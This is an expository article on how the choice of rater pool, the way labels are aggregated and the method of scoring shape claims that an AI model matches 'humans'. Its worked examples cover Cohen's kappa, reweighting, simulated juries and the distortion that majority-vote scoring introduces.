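# Human Disagreement and the Choice of Reference Population in Comparisons of AI Models with People

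## What it means to compare a model with "humans"

Researchers and companies often judge an AI model by giving it and people the same questions, or by asking people to rate its answers, and then report that the model matches, beats or falls short of "humans". They do this in tests of reading, medical diagnosis, content moderation and moral judgment. Every comparison relies on a particular group of people and a rule for summarizing their answers, although the word "humans" suggests a single fixed standard. People disagree, often for good reasons, so a different group or rule can change the result.

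Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe how medical experts and paid online workers labelled whether a sentence expressed a causal relation between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The sentence reported that a certain physician was the first to identify the relationship between the two. The experts marked a causal relation because they knew that one exists. The online workers read the sentence more literally and marked none. Both answers are defensible, but a model that answers "causes" gets full marks if the experts' label is treated as correct and zero if the online workers' label is.

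Raters are people who judge items for a dataset or test, and the rater pool is the group of raters who took part. The reference population is the group researchers want to draw a conclusion about, which may differ from the rater pool. This is a familiar problem in psychology, where most samples come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

### Three claims that use the word "human"

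A performance claim says that a model does a task as well as people do. To check it, researchers need a correct answer that doesn't depend on the people in the comparison. In chess, the result of the game provides one, regardless of opinions about the moves. The haemophilia sentence provides no such answer, so researchers have to treat somebody's answer as correct.

A likeness claim holds that the model behaves as people do. The evidence for it has to be a record of what people actually do, including their mistakes and disagreements. A chess program that beats every grandmaster fails this test badly. A model meant to replace survey respondents would also fail if it always gave the most popular answer, because no real population answers that way.

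An approval claim is a claim that people would endorse what the model does. Supporting it requires people's judgments of the model's behavior, because what people approve of can differ a great deal from what they do themselves. Most people make arithmetic mistakes but would object to a tax program that made them as often. People may also approve of an answer that is wrong but well written, so approval is weak evidence of performance.

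An alignment claim is a statement that a model's values, judgments or behaviour agree with those of people. It can mean that the model resembles people or that people approve of what it does, and writers do not always say which. People tell small lies, for example, but they may not want a model to lie as often as they do.

### How people's answers become a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with the answers that count as correct. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps in making a labelled dataset. The makers select the texts or images, define what they want to capture, such as offensiveness, and write a list of permitted labels with guidelines for applying them. Several raters then label the items. The makers measure how far the raters agree, then merge their labels into one per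 item, called the gold label.

Merging raters' labels into one removes their disagreement from the data. Dataset makers can also suppress disagreement earlier by training raters more closely, or settle it afterwards through discussion. But in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) find that some form of majority vote is the most common method because it is the fastest and cheapest. Sometimes no vote is possible because an item has only one rater. Aroyo and Welty reported in 2015 that standard practice often sent more than 90% of items to a single rater, with a small overlap for measuring agreement.

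Their own data show that taking the most popular answer can hide disagreement. For each of 20 medical sentences, 10 to 15 online workers chose the relation it expressed, and they could choose more than one. One sentence drew thirteen votes, all for "symptom". Another drew five votes for "causes", four for "side effect", three for "manifestation", two for "symptom" and one for "associated with". If the makers keep only the most popular choice, each sentence gets one gold label, the two labels count equally, and a test marks every other answer wrong. Moving a single vote on the divided sentence from "causes" to "side effect" would change its correct answer.

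A gold label can also poorly represent the judgments of the people who produced it. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study of emotion recognition in which raters, on average, agreed with the majority less than half the time. Agreement was much higher in a radiology study with 13 experts and 427 images, but no radiologist agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases.

People's judgments also shape models before any test. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score responses so that the scores predict these choices, and then adjust the language model towards responses with high scores. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores.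 If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap between the scores is about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every rater is close to indifferent or 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Either way, training pushes the model towards A. Some developers replace the raters with a large language model, called an LLM judge. It is then unclear whose judgments the LLM judge reproduces.

### Measuring agreement

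Before merging labels, dataset makers usually report inter-rater agreement, which is how much raters agree beyond chance. The correction for chance matters because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time, and very often if both choose one label much more often than the other.

Cohen's kappa makes this correction for two raters. Suppose that A and B each label the same 100 comments as toxic or not toxic:

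| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A: not toxic | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 comments, so observed agreement is 0.80. For chance agreement, imagine that each rater keeps the same overall habits but hands out labels blindly. Both would say "toxic" on 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875 of the comments, and both would say "not toxic" on 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.4875. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.575. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters in fact fill:

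κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Now suppose that toxic comments are rare. The raters agree that 2 comments are toxic and 78 are fine, and each rater calls 10 more toxic that the other calls fine. Observed agreement is still 0.80, so a report of "80% agreement" would describe both cases, but expected agreement rises to about 0.79 and kappa falls to roughly 0.05.

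Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha calculates expected disagreement from the pooled labels of all raters. In the table above, 60 of the 200 labels are "toxic", so two labels drawn at random from the pool differ with probability 0.42. Observed disagreement is 0.20, so alpha is again about 0.53. Alpha therefore adds little when there are only two raters and two labels. It is more useful when hundreds of online workers each label a few items, because it works with any number of raters and doesn't require every rater to label every item. It also allows for degrees of disagreement. On a five-point scale, researchers can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller difference than a 1 against a 5.

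Raters can agree closely without producing good labels. Aroyo and Welty found that increasingly precise guidelines remove disagreement by forcing raters into choices they may not believe. Their example is a 2002 project on extracting facts from text, whose guidelines told raters to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the nation's capital counts as placing her in the capital.

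In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) go further and call agreement coefficients inherently biased, because a project can reach a high score by dropping the raters or labels that diverge. The fault seems to lie in how people use the coefficients. A kappa of 0.53 is a correct measure of how far two raters agreed, but problems arise when a project treats it as a grade for its data and tries to raise it.

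A more basic limitation is that a single coefficient cannot distinguish random disagreement from disagreement between groups. Ten raters whose answers vary at random can produce the same value as ten who split into two consistent groups. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) points to a separate measure, a polarisation index that compares agreement within groups of raters with agreement between them.

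### Disagreement as information

For a long time, researchers mostly treated disagreement as error to be removed. Statistical methods going back to Dawid and Skene (1979) assume that each item has one hidden true label and each rater has a personal pattern of errors, and they estimate both together from the labels. Xu and Jurgens (2026) explain in *Beyond Consensus* that such models attribute disagreement to unreliable raters rather than ambiguous items. Later versions add a term for an item's difficulty but still assume one true label.

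Aroyo and Welty challenged that assumption in 2015. They listed seven "myths" of data labelling, including that every item has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad and that one rater is enough. Their most persuasive evidence is a pair of sentences about antibiotics and typhus. One calls antibiotics the first-line treatment, and raters agreed on it completely. The other mentions that antibiotics were in short supply and that DDT was used in wartime against the insects that carry typhus. Some raters thought it expressed "treats" and others "prevents". The amount of disagreement reflected how clearly each sentence expressed a relation, and a majority vote would have discarded this information. Aroyo and Welty also concluded, much more broadly, that outside mathematics truth is entirely relative. The typhus example doesn't support that, because raters disagreed about what the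 sentence conveys, not about whether antibiotics treat typhus.

More ratings do not always settle a disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism detection in Arabic dialects, cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and noise alone could not account for it. They found plausible variation in at least a fifth of their data.

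In 2021 Basile and colleagues extended the argument to testing. Researchers had begun to train models on labels that reflected raters' disagreement, but they still scored those models against a single gold label, which penalises a model for reflecting that disagreement. Around the same time Basile helped create the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, an online call to action. According to Frenda and colleagues, it called for researchers to avoid publishing merged labels alone, promote the approach among colleagues, and send in links to datasets with disaggregated labels, which keep each rater's answer separate.

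Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, introduced the current name, human label variation, for plausible differences between people's labels. The term excludes plain errors such as lapses of attention. Often several views can hold at once, whereas "disagreement" implies that they cannot. In one of her examples, a person who is asked whether everything is OK replies "I'm just mad at my agent", which could be read as a yes or a no. A year after Basile and colleagues' complaint, she also noted that most papers with new methods for learning from variation still tested them against gold labels.

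Perspectivism is the view that datasets should preserve raters' differing judgments. In its weak form, researchers collect and keep the separate labels, and in its strong form they also use them to train and test models. A simple strong method is to include each training item once for every label it received, so the medical sentence above that divided raters would appear five times as "causes", four times as "side effect" and so on. Another is to replace the gold label with a soft label, which gives the share of raters who chose each answer.

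Writers distinguish the two forms of perspectivism slightly differently. For Cabitza and colleagues, who introduced the distinction, experts who discuss their views and then agree on one answer are practising weak perspectivism, even though no separate labels remain. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which applies these ideas to political science, also describes weak perspectivism as ending in a single label. Frenda and colleagues associate the weak form with collecting and analysing disaggregated labels. If a project keeps the separate labels, others can later recombine them for a different reference population, which is impossible if the project consulted widely but kept only the merged label.

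The idea now has an established research community. The NLPerspectives workshop has met every year since 2022, and its 2025 meeting hosted the third edition of a shared competition on learning from disagreement. In surveys published in 2026, researchers treat the basic point as settled and debate its implications. Xu and Jurgens review more than 120 works and describe a shift from models that infer a single hidden truth to models that predict how individual raters, groups or whole populations would answer.

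Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers from seven conferences and make the political argument that majority voting silences minorities and tends to default to a Western, white, male view. Their thematic reading shows that many researchers share this worry, but it can't show how often majority voting changes a result. One figure they cite gives some idea. In a system that lets users choose the make-up of a simulated jury, changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

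Beigman Klebanov and Beigman took an opposing position in 2009, proposing to test models only on easy items, those on which raters largely agree. Basile and colleagues object that this discards information and hides the real nature of the task. Which side is right seems to depend on the claim. Testing only on agreed items is reasonable for a performance claim, as long as nobody applies the result to the other items, but for a likeness claim it removes the items where a model could differ most from people.

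### Three sources of disagreement

Perspectivism does not require treating every label as equally good. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how readers link sentences, warns that variation can also come from raters who misread the material. Existing taxonomies differ in detail, but most of their categories fit under three headings.

- **Slips by the rater.** A tired or distracted person gives an answer that they would themselves reject on another day.
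- **Ambiguity in the item.** The text or image supports more than one reading. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which grammar leaves it open whether the bird or the cage does the talking.
- **Differences between people.** Raters understand the item equally well and apply different standards, so that one finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another does not.

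The term "human label variation" covers disagreement caused by ambiguity or by differences between people, but not by slips. Xu and Jurgens also list task design as a separate source of disagreement, though it mostly acts through the other three. For example, a vague question makes an item ambiguous, and a long, badly paid session produces slips.

Asking the same person twice seems like a good way to tell these sources apart, since people should repeat their convictions more reliably than their slips. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. This limits what we can infer about a person's view from a single label, though some of the reversals surely came from ambiguous items rather than carelessness.

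Repetition has a blind spot as well, which Chew and colleagues bring out in a statistical model. In their account, the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t depends on

- μ_j, the reading of the item that people share
- δ_ij, this rater's own stable departure from that reading
- β_j, how ambiguous or difficult the item is for everyone
- ρ_i, the rater's lasting tendencies across items
- σ_ijt, the passing influences of the moment.

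Slips contribute mainly to σ, ambiguity to β, and differences between people to δ. ρ is harder to interpret. A rater who thinks sarcasm is offensive but regularly misses it will give the same answer every time, even though that answer is wrong by the rater's own standard. Consistency alone doesn't distinguish this rater from one who notices the sarcasm and doesn't mind it.

Chew and colleagues fitted simplified versions of the model to 500 inference items with four raters each. When they counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, differences between items explained far more of the variation in errors than differences between raters did (a variance of 0.55 against 0.09). They then counted a label as an error only if the rater rejected their own earlier reasoning two months later. Under this definition, differences between items explained almost nothing (0.00) and differences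 between raters explained a great deal (1.41). The apparent source of the errors therefore depended on how a correct answer was defined. Four raters are too few to estimate precisely how much raters differ in general, and the exact figures could be quite different with another four.

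## Choosing whose judgments count

The purpose of a comparison usually determines whose judgments it needs. A hospital that wants a model to read X-rays should compare it with the radiologists who read them now. A polling company that wants to replace survey respondents with a model should compare it with the people it would otherwise have surveyed. The choice is harder for approval claims, because several groups may have a right to be asked. The owner of a website with a filter for offensive comments could ask the site's users, the people the comments insult, the country's adults, experts on hate speech, or a sample of people worldwide.

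### Five candidate populations

Users are the obvious choice for a product, since they have to live with how it behaves, but they are rarely the people who labelled its training data. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing framework designed around this gap. In its basic version, one set of people supplies the training labels and a separate set stands in for users in the test. One of its measures scores the model for each user separately and averages the scores, so a person who labelled a thousand comments counts no more than one who labelled twenty. Asking only users still leaves out non-users, including people who left a website because its filter failed to catch abuse, and their absence makes the filter look better than it is.

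Many decisions also affect people who don't use the product. A bank employee uses a credit-scoring model, but its scores affect whether the applicant gets a loan. People whom a comment insults may notice things that others miss. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) suggest having many women of different backgrounds label posts that contain slurs against women. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of the moral judgments behind "cancelling" celebrities, sought out raters with an interest in the subject: 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers. The resulting pool was not demographically balanced, and people who care enough to take part probably hold stronger views than those who don't. It can also be unclear who is affected. A filter affects both the person whose comment it deletes and the person the comment insults, and they will often disagree.

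A country's adults are a natural choice for rules that bind everyone, such as how a government chatbot may address the public. Researchers can check a national sample against the census, which they can't do for a sample of "people affected by offensive comments". But a small group's views may barely affect the result from a national sample. Suppose a post insults a minority who make up 2% of adults, and 90% of the minority and 40% of everyone else find it offensive. In a perfectly representative sample, 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 40% = 41% of people find the post offensive, only one percentage point more than if the minority were left out, so the majority label is "not offensive".

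Specialists are the best choice when a question has an answer that training helps people find. Their training gives them less authority over what other people should have to tolerate, and it isn't always clear who the specialists are. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic raters. Either group could count as the specialists, since the academics presumably knew more about labelling and the community members knew more about how people around them talk.

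The last candidate is all of humanity, which is what phrases such as "human values" and "human cognition" refer to. A company with users in most countries could reasonably be expected to answer to all of them. But nobody has a representative sample of humanity, and even with a perfect one, researchers would need a rule for combining the answers. If every person counts equally, the most populous countries have the most influence, whereas weighting countries equally gives one Icelander as much influence as several thousand Indians.

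In practice, researchers often use the annotators who are easiest to recruit. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of everyday moral norms, relied on 137 workers, of whom 89% were white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. The pool for *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), a dataset about warmth and competence, was similar, with 86% of raters born in the United States or the United Kingdom and 74% white. Both projects published these figures, so readers can at least see whose judgments a model has matched.

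### Centaur and "human cognition"

The most ambitious recent claim about people in general concerns Centaur, a language model that predicts what participants do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by further training Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on a dataset called Psych-101. Psych-101 contains written transcripts of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. The tasks included finding the best-paying slot machine and memorising lists of words.

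The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a participant actually made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

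This is strong evidence that Centaur predicts these participants, but it doesn't show whether they represent humanity. The team chose experiments that had public data for every trial, could be turned into text without losing much information, and together covered a wide range of topics. None of these criteria concerns who took part, so the dataset reflects psychology's usual samples. Binz and colleagues acknowledge a "strong bias" towards WEIRD participants and say they neglected information about individual differences.

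The test on unseen participants can't show how much this matters, because those participants came from the same experiments as the rest. On experiments missing from its training data, including one on logical reasoning, Centaur again predicted people better than Llama did. This shows that it can handle new tasks, but not that it can predict people from new populations.

Most of the published criticism of Centaur is about the word "cognition" rather than "human". *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 but objects that the team never put the model through severe tests, that the model lacks the basic limits of a human mind, and that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term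 memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

In another test, described in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed multiple-choice questions from Centaur's training data to include the instruction "Please choose option A". Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been correct before the change, which suggests that it relied more on patterns in the data than on the questions themselves. However, Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and did not address the result on unseen participants. Live Science asked the Centaur team about the criticism and had received no reply by publication. Binz had already told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind.

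Centaur's developers have done more than their critics to address the question of who took part. In an earlier version of *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) invited anyone to contribute data to a larger collection, partly to correct the WEIRD bias. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting collection, Psych-201, which has 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. It adds several cross-cultural studies and studies of how behaviour changes with age, but it still contains only what researchers chose to send. The defensible claim for the original Centaur is that it predicts the choices of people like those in Psych-101, in experiments that work as text. That may extend to most of humanity for some tasks, but researchers would need to test it.

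### How the rater pool changes the labels

A narrow rater pool would do little harm if everyone gave similar answers. In *Turkers, Scholars, “Arafat” and “Peace”*, Sen, Giesel and colleagues (2015) tested whether people do so when judging how closely two concepts are related, a task that seems to be more about knowledge than opinion. Researchers use such judgments to test algorithms that estimate relatedness. The team collected 7,921 judgments from 39 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and from 72 scholars.

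The Mechanical Turk workers' gold labels differed significantly from those of other communities, and algorithms that did well against the workers' labels did significantly worse against the others'. A developer who tested only against the workers' labels would therefore have overestimated how well the algorithms served scholars. With 111 raters in all, the study is too small to establish how large the gap is between workers and scholars in general. But it shows that hiring online workers isn't a neutral way to find out what "people" think, even for a fairly factual question.

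Raters' own beliefs can affect how they judge offensive language. In a study by Sap and colleagues (2022), summarised by Maurer and colleagues, more conservative raters gave lower toxicity scores than other raters to anti-Black statements, but higher scores to posts in African American English. A pool with many such raters would therefore shift scores down for one kind of post and up for the other, so no single correction for "lenient" or "strict" raters would repair the labels.

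Groups of raters are often difficult to compare because different raters see different items. In a hate speech dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters seemed to respond differently to posts with many misspellings, slang words and non-Latin characters. But the dataset happened to have more Hindu raters on those posts, and these raters tended to rate the posts as not hateful. The apparent effect of religion may therefore come from which posts the Hindu raters received.

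DICES, a dataset for judging the safety of chatbot conversations, avoids this problem. In one part of it, Aroyo and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had all 123 raters judge all 350 conversations, producing 43,050 sets of answers. They flagged 19 raters as unreliable but kept those raters' data in the release. Datasets usually have three to five ratings per item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, describe DICES as one of the rare datasets in which every rater judged every item.

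Researchers can therefore hold the conversations fixed and change only the raters. For any one conversation, they could form 302,621 panels of three from the 123 people and see how often the majority label changes. They can also compare older with younger raters, or men with women. DICES includes labels from trust and safety specialists, with their reasons, so researchers can also compare specialists with other raters on the same conversations. But dividing 123 people by age, gender and ethnicity at the same time leaves few people in each group.

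### What a group average says about a person

Even when groups differ, there is only weak evidence that a rater's group is a good guide to how that rater will judge an item. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, asked 262 people to rate how offensive online comments were on a five-point scale. After adjustment for which comments each person saw, Black raters' scores were about 0.3 points higher than white raters' and about 0.6 points higher than Hispanic or Latino raters'.

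Maurer and colleagues analysed the same data and found that no demographic trait had a reliable effect on its own. They suggest that the difference may come from their model, which gave every rater a personal baseline before testing whether group membership had any further effect. The 262 people gave 13,036 ratings, or about 50 each. An analysis that ignores these repeated ratings can treat 50 ratings from one person almost as if they came from 50 people. If a group has only ten members in the pool and two of them are very lenient, the whole group then looks reliably lenient.

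They applied this method to four datasets of harmful language with more than 200,000 labels in total. They counted an effect only if its 90% credible interval excluded zero, in a model that pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero. They acknowledge that this standard is strict, so a trait that fails it could still matter a little. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater trait met the standard by itself. The effects that met it often involved a combination of factors. Words from lists of hateful terms raised the ratings given by older people more than those given by younger people. In another dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals, so averaging over politics would hide most of the age difference.

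For a third dataset, the researchers split 4,309 raters at random into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. The only rater trait that had an effect on its own in both halves was an attitude, the importance a person gives to protecting vulnerable people from harm.

In the fourth dataset, the best predictors were whether a rater was fine with seeing the particular post and whether they wanted it removed. These predictors are of limited use because wanting a post removed is close to judging it toxic, and raters can't answer either question until they have seen the post.

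Attempts to predict individual answers support the same conclusion. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, modeled individual raters' toxicity judgments and found no convincing evidence that adding demographic traits improved the models. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned large language models for a similar purpose and again found no relevant association with raters' backgrounds. Some of their tests used raters who were absent from the training data, which matters because a model trained on a person's labels can learn that person's habits and appear to have learned something about the group.

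Psych-201 gave a similar result outside language labelling. Binz and colleagues told models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details, when available, before asking for predictions. Accuracy barely changed, with effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The details made little difference even in experiments on development, where behaviour is known to change with age.

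The 2023 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues takes its title from the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about individuals from figures about their group. If 70% of a group call a post offensive, it would be wrong to conclude that a particular member does, since three in ten do not. The mistake can be worse when the only figures are for whole areas. Districts with more elderly residents might report more posts as offensive even if young residents make most of the reports.

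The make-up of a pool can still decide a majority vote when opinion is close to evenly divided, even if group membership is nearly useless for predicting one person's answer. Suppose 45% of group X and 55% of group Y judged an item offensive. Knowing someone's group would let a researcher guess their answer correctly only 55% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Yet a large pool of X alone would produce the label "not offensive", and a large pool of Y alone would produce "offensive".

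### Reweighting the answers

A project that has kept its disaggregated labels can partly correct an unbalanced pool. The method, which pollsters use routinely, is to work out the share of each group that gave an answer and then combine the shares in the proportions of the reference population:

share in the population = (X's part of the population × share of X) + (Y's part × share of Y)

Suppose 30% of group X and 70% of group Y call the post offensive, and a pool of 100 raters has 80 people from X and 20 from Y.

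| | Part that is X | Part that is Y | Calculation | Call it offensive | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater pool | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% | 38% | Not offensive |
| Reference population | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70% | 54% | Offensive |

The label changes even though nobody changed their mind. With these two groups, this happens whenever X falls below half of the population. A model that answers "not offensive" is correct under the first row's label but incorrect under the second's.

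The same calculation can be done by weighting each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Each member of X gets 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and each member of Y gets 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so one rater from Y counts as much as six from X. The result therefore depends heavily on 20 people and is less certain than a pool of 100 suggests. If both groups are random samples, the 95% margin of error around the 54% is roughly plus or minus 13 percentage points. The true figure could easily be below half, so this pool is too small to say with confidence that the label flips.

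Smaller groups of raters make the problem much worse. With five raters per item, drawn at random from a pool that is 80% X, about a third of items (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%) have no rater from Y. With three raters, about half have none. Weighting can't recover the opinions missing from these items. Maurer and colleagues point out that a dataset's raters may reflect a country as a whole even though many items are rated only by members of the majority. A table of overall demographics, which is what most readers see, doesn't reveal this. When just one of five raters is from Y, that person determines 60% of the weighted result.

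Reweighting also assumes that the members of a group who took part resemble those who didn't. Suppose that 70% of the raters from Y call the post offensive, but only 50% of everyone in Y would, because online work attracts a particular kind of person. The true share in the population is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50% = 42%, so the original label was right and reweighting introduced an error. More raters from the same source would not help, since they would only make the estimate of 70% more precise.

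Researchers can correct for such a difference only if they have measured the trait behind it and know how common it is in the population. The studies above suggest that such corrections will often fail where they matter most. Attitudes seem to predict judgments of offensive language better than age or gender do, but a census doesn't record how much people care about protecting the vulnerable. Even when researchers have measured traits such as age and politics, balancing each one separately may still leave too few older conservatives, and dividing the pool by both at once leaves fewer people in each group.

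### Simulated juries

Jury learning, the simulated-jury system that Gordon and colleagues (2022) built, fills some of these gaps with a model's predictions. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, a model uses the text and an individual rater's identity and demographic traits to predict how that rater would vote. The user then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system combines the predicted votes of suitable jurors.

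For the post above, a jury of twelve that matched the rater pool would have about ten members from X and two from Y, and would cast on average 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4 votes for "offensive". A jury that matched the reference population would have about five from X and seven from Y, and would cast 6.4 on average. That majority is so narrow that juries with the same make-up would often disagree, so it would be unwise to rely on just one.

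The method has advantages over reweighting. It can estimate how members of Y would judge a post that none of them rated, and it requires whoever runs the filter to state whose votes count. It also predicts individual raters' judgments rather than treating everyone in a group as interchangeable, which reduces the risk of the ecological fallacy.

But the votes are predictions, and they are likely to be worst for the groups that most need them. If a dataset has only a handful of raters from some minority, the model has little data on that group and may well predict its votes from patterns in everyone else's. The jury would then look diverse but vote like the majority. Gordon and colleagues trained their system on a dataset in which, according to Pandita and colleagues, 17,280 raters labelled about 108,000 comments. That pool is large, but it includes only people who signed up to label comments.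 Giving a group more seats doesn't help if its raters are unlike the rest of the group. The best check is to ask some real members of the group about new posts and compare their answers with the predicted votes.

Researchers can also keep the groups' judgments separate. Xu and Jurgens describe a method called NUTMEG, which estimates how reliable the raters in each group are and produces a separate label for each group. For the example post, it might return "not offensive" for X and "offensive" for Y. The website's owner would still have to decide whether to remove the post, and would have to tell one group why its answer didn't prevail.

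## Telling mistakes from legitimate disagreement

When ten people label an item and split seven to three, the split alone doesn't show whether the three are mistaken. Three radiologists who overlook a tumour have made a mistake, and a model that also overlooks it deserves no credit for agreeing with them. But people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without any of them being wrong. To score a model fairly, researchers have to decide which kind of disagreement they have, and many datasets contain both.

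### Correct answers and the cost of errors

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) bases the choice of scoring method on two properties of a task. Objectivity means that each item has a correct answer regardless of what people think. Equanimity means that a wrong answer does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one.

| Does each item have a correct answer? | Does every error cost the same? | Can anyone check the answer? | Recommended scoring |
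|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | – | Against each rater separately, then average |
| Yes | No | Either | The same, as a practical approximation |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Against the checked answers |
| Yes | Yes | No | No justified method |

Radiology has objectivity, because a tumour is either there or it isn't. For the patient it also has equanimity, since a missed tumour does the same harm whether 60% or 90% of radiologists would have spotted it. The model should then be scored against biopsies, surgery or long-term follow-up, even if these are available for only some patients. For the hospital, though, missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught could do more legal and reputational damage than missing one that 60% would have caught. Equanimity then fails, and Resnick and colleagues suggest scoring the model against individual radiologists' labels, because the level of agreement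 shows how obvious each case was.

That suggestion works badly for hard cases. Suppose a scan shows a real tumour that only 40% of radiologists detect. A model that detects the tumour agrees with 40%, while a model that misses it agrees with 60% and gets the higher score. A hospital with biopsy results would do better to score models against those results and give extra weight to errors on obvious cases. Resnick and colleagues accept that other formulas could express the hospital's priorities, but prefer theirs because it needs only the raters' labels.

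In content moderation, whether disagreement between raters is a mistake or legitimate can depend on how the platform treats its policy. A platform may hold that its detailed policy settles every case. If raters then split over whether a post is "dehumanising", the post is hard to judge but still has one correct answer. Or the platform may treat the policy as general guidance, so that a post is very dehumanising if 90% of raters call it dehumanising and somewhat dehumanising if 60% do. Even a platform that takes the first view may care more about getting the clear cases right, which would again rule out equanimity.

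### Why a majority vote distorts the score

When there is no correct answer, Resnick and colleagues define a model's usefulness as its expected score against a randomly chosen person's answer. If the score is simple agreement, a model's true score on an item is the share of people who would give the same answer. They use a simple case to prove that the usual practice of scoring against a panel's majority vote does not measure this quantity.

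Suppose that 60% of people would answer "yes" to every item in a test, and a model always answers "yes". It agrees with 60% of people, so its true score is 60%. Now let a panel of randomly chosen raters vote on each item and count the model as correct when it matches the majority. With three raters, "yes" wins if all three choose it (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which together makes 64.8%. Larger panels push the score higher:

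| Raters on the panel | Model's expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

The score approaches 100% as the panel grows, although the model hasn't changed and four people in ten still disagree with it. A larger panel is more likely to find the most common answer, but its vote doesn't show how many people disagreed with that answer.

The distortion can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose four of every ten posts each offend 90% of people, and the other six each offend 40%. A filter that flags everything agrees with 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60% of individual judgments, and a filter that flags nothing agrees with 40%. The first filter matches the majority vote of a very large panel on four posts in ten, and the second matches it on six.

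The remedy is to score the model against each rater separately and then average the scores. If a model matches one rater on 70% of items, another on 60% and a third on 80%, its score is 70%. Using a single randomly chosen rater would give the right score on average, but using several reduces the effect of chance. This method corrects the distortion from combining raters' answers by vote, but the average will still be unrepresentative if the raters are.

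Scores calculated this way look low. On an item that divides people 60 to 40, no answer can score above 60%, so a moderation model with 80% agreement may be close to the best possible. Resnick and colleagues therefore also compare the model with groups of people. Their measure, rater equivalence, is the smallest number of people whose combined judgment scores better than the model's.

### When nobody can check the correct answer

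The figures for the growing panel mean something different if each item has a correct answer. If every rater independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 98% of the time, which is a good reason to take a vote. But raters' errors are often not independent. If an item misleads most people, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong.

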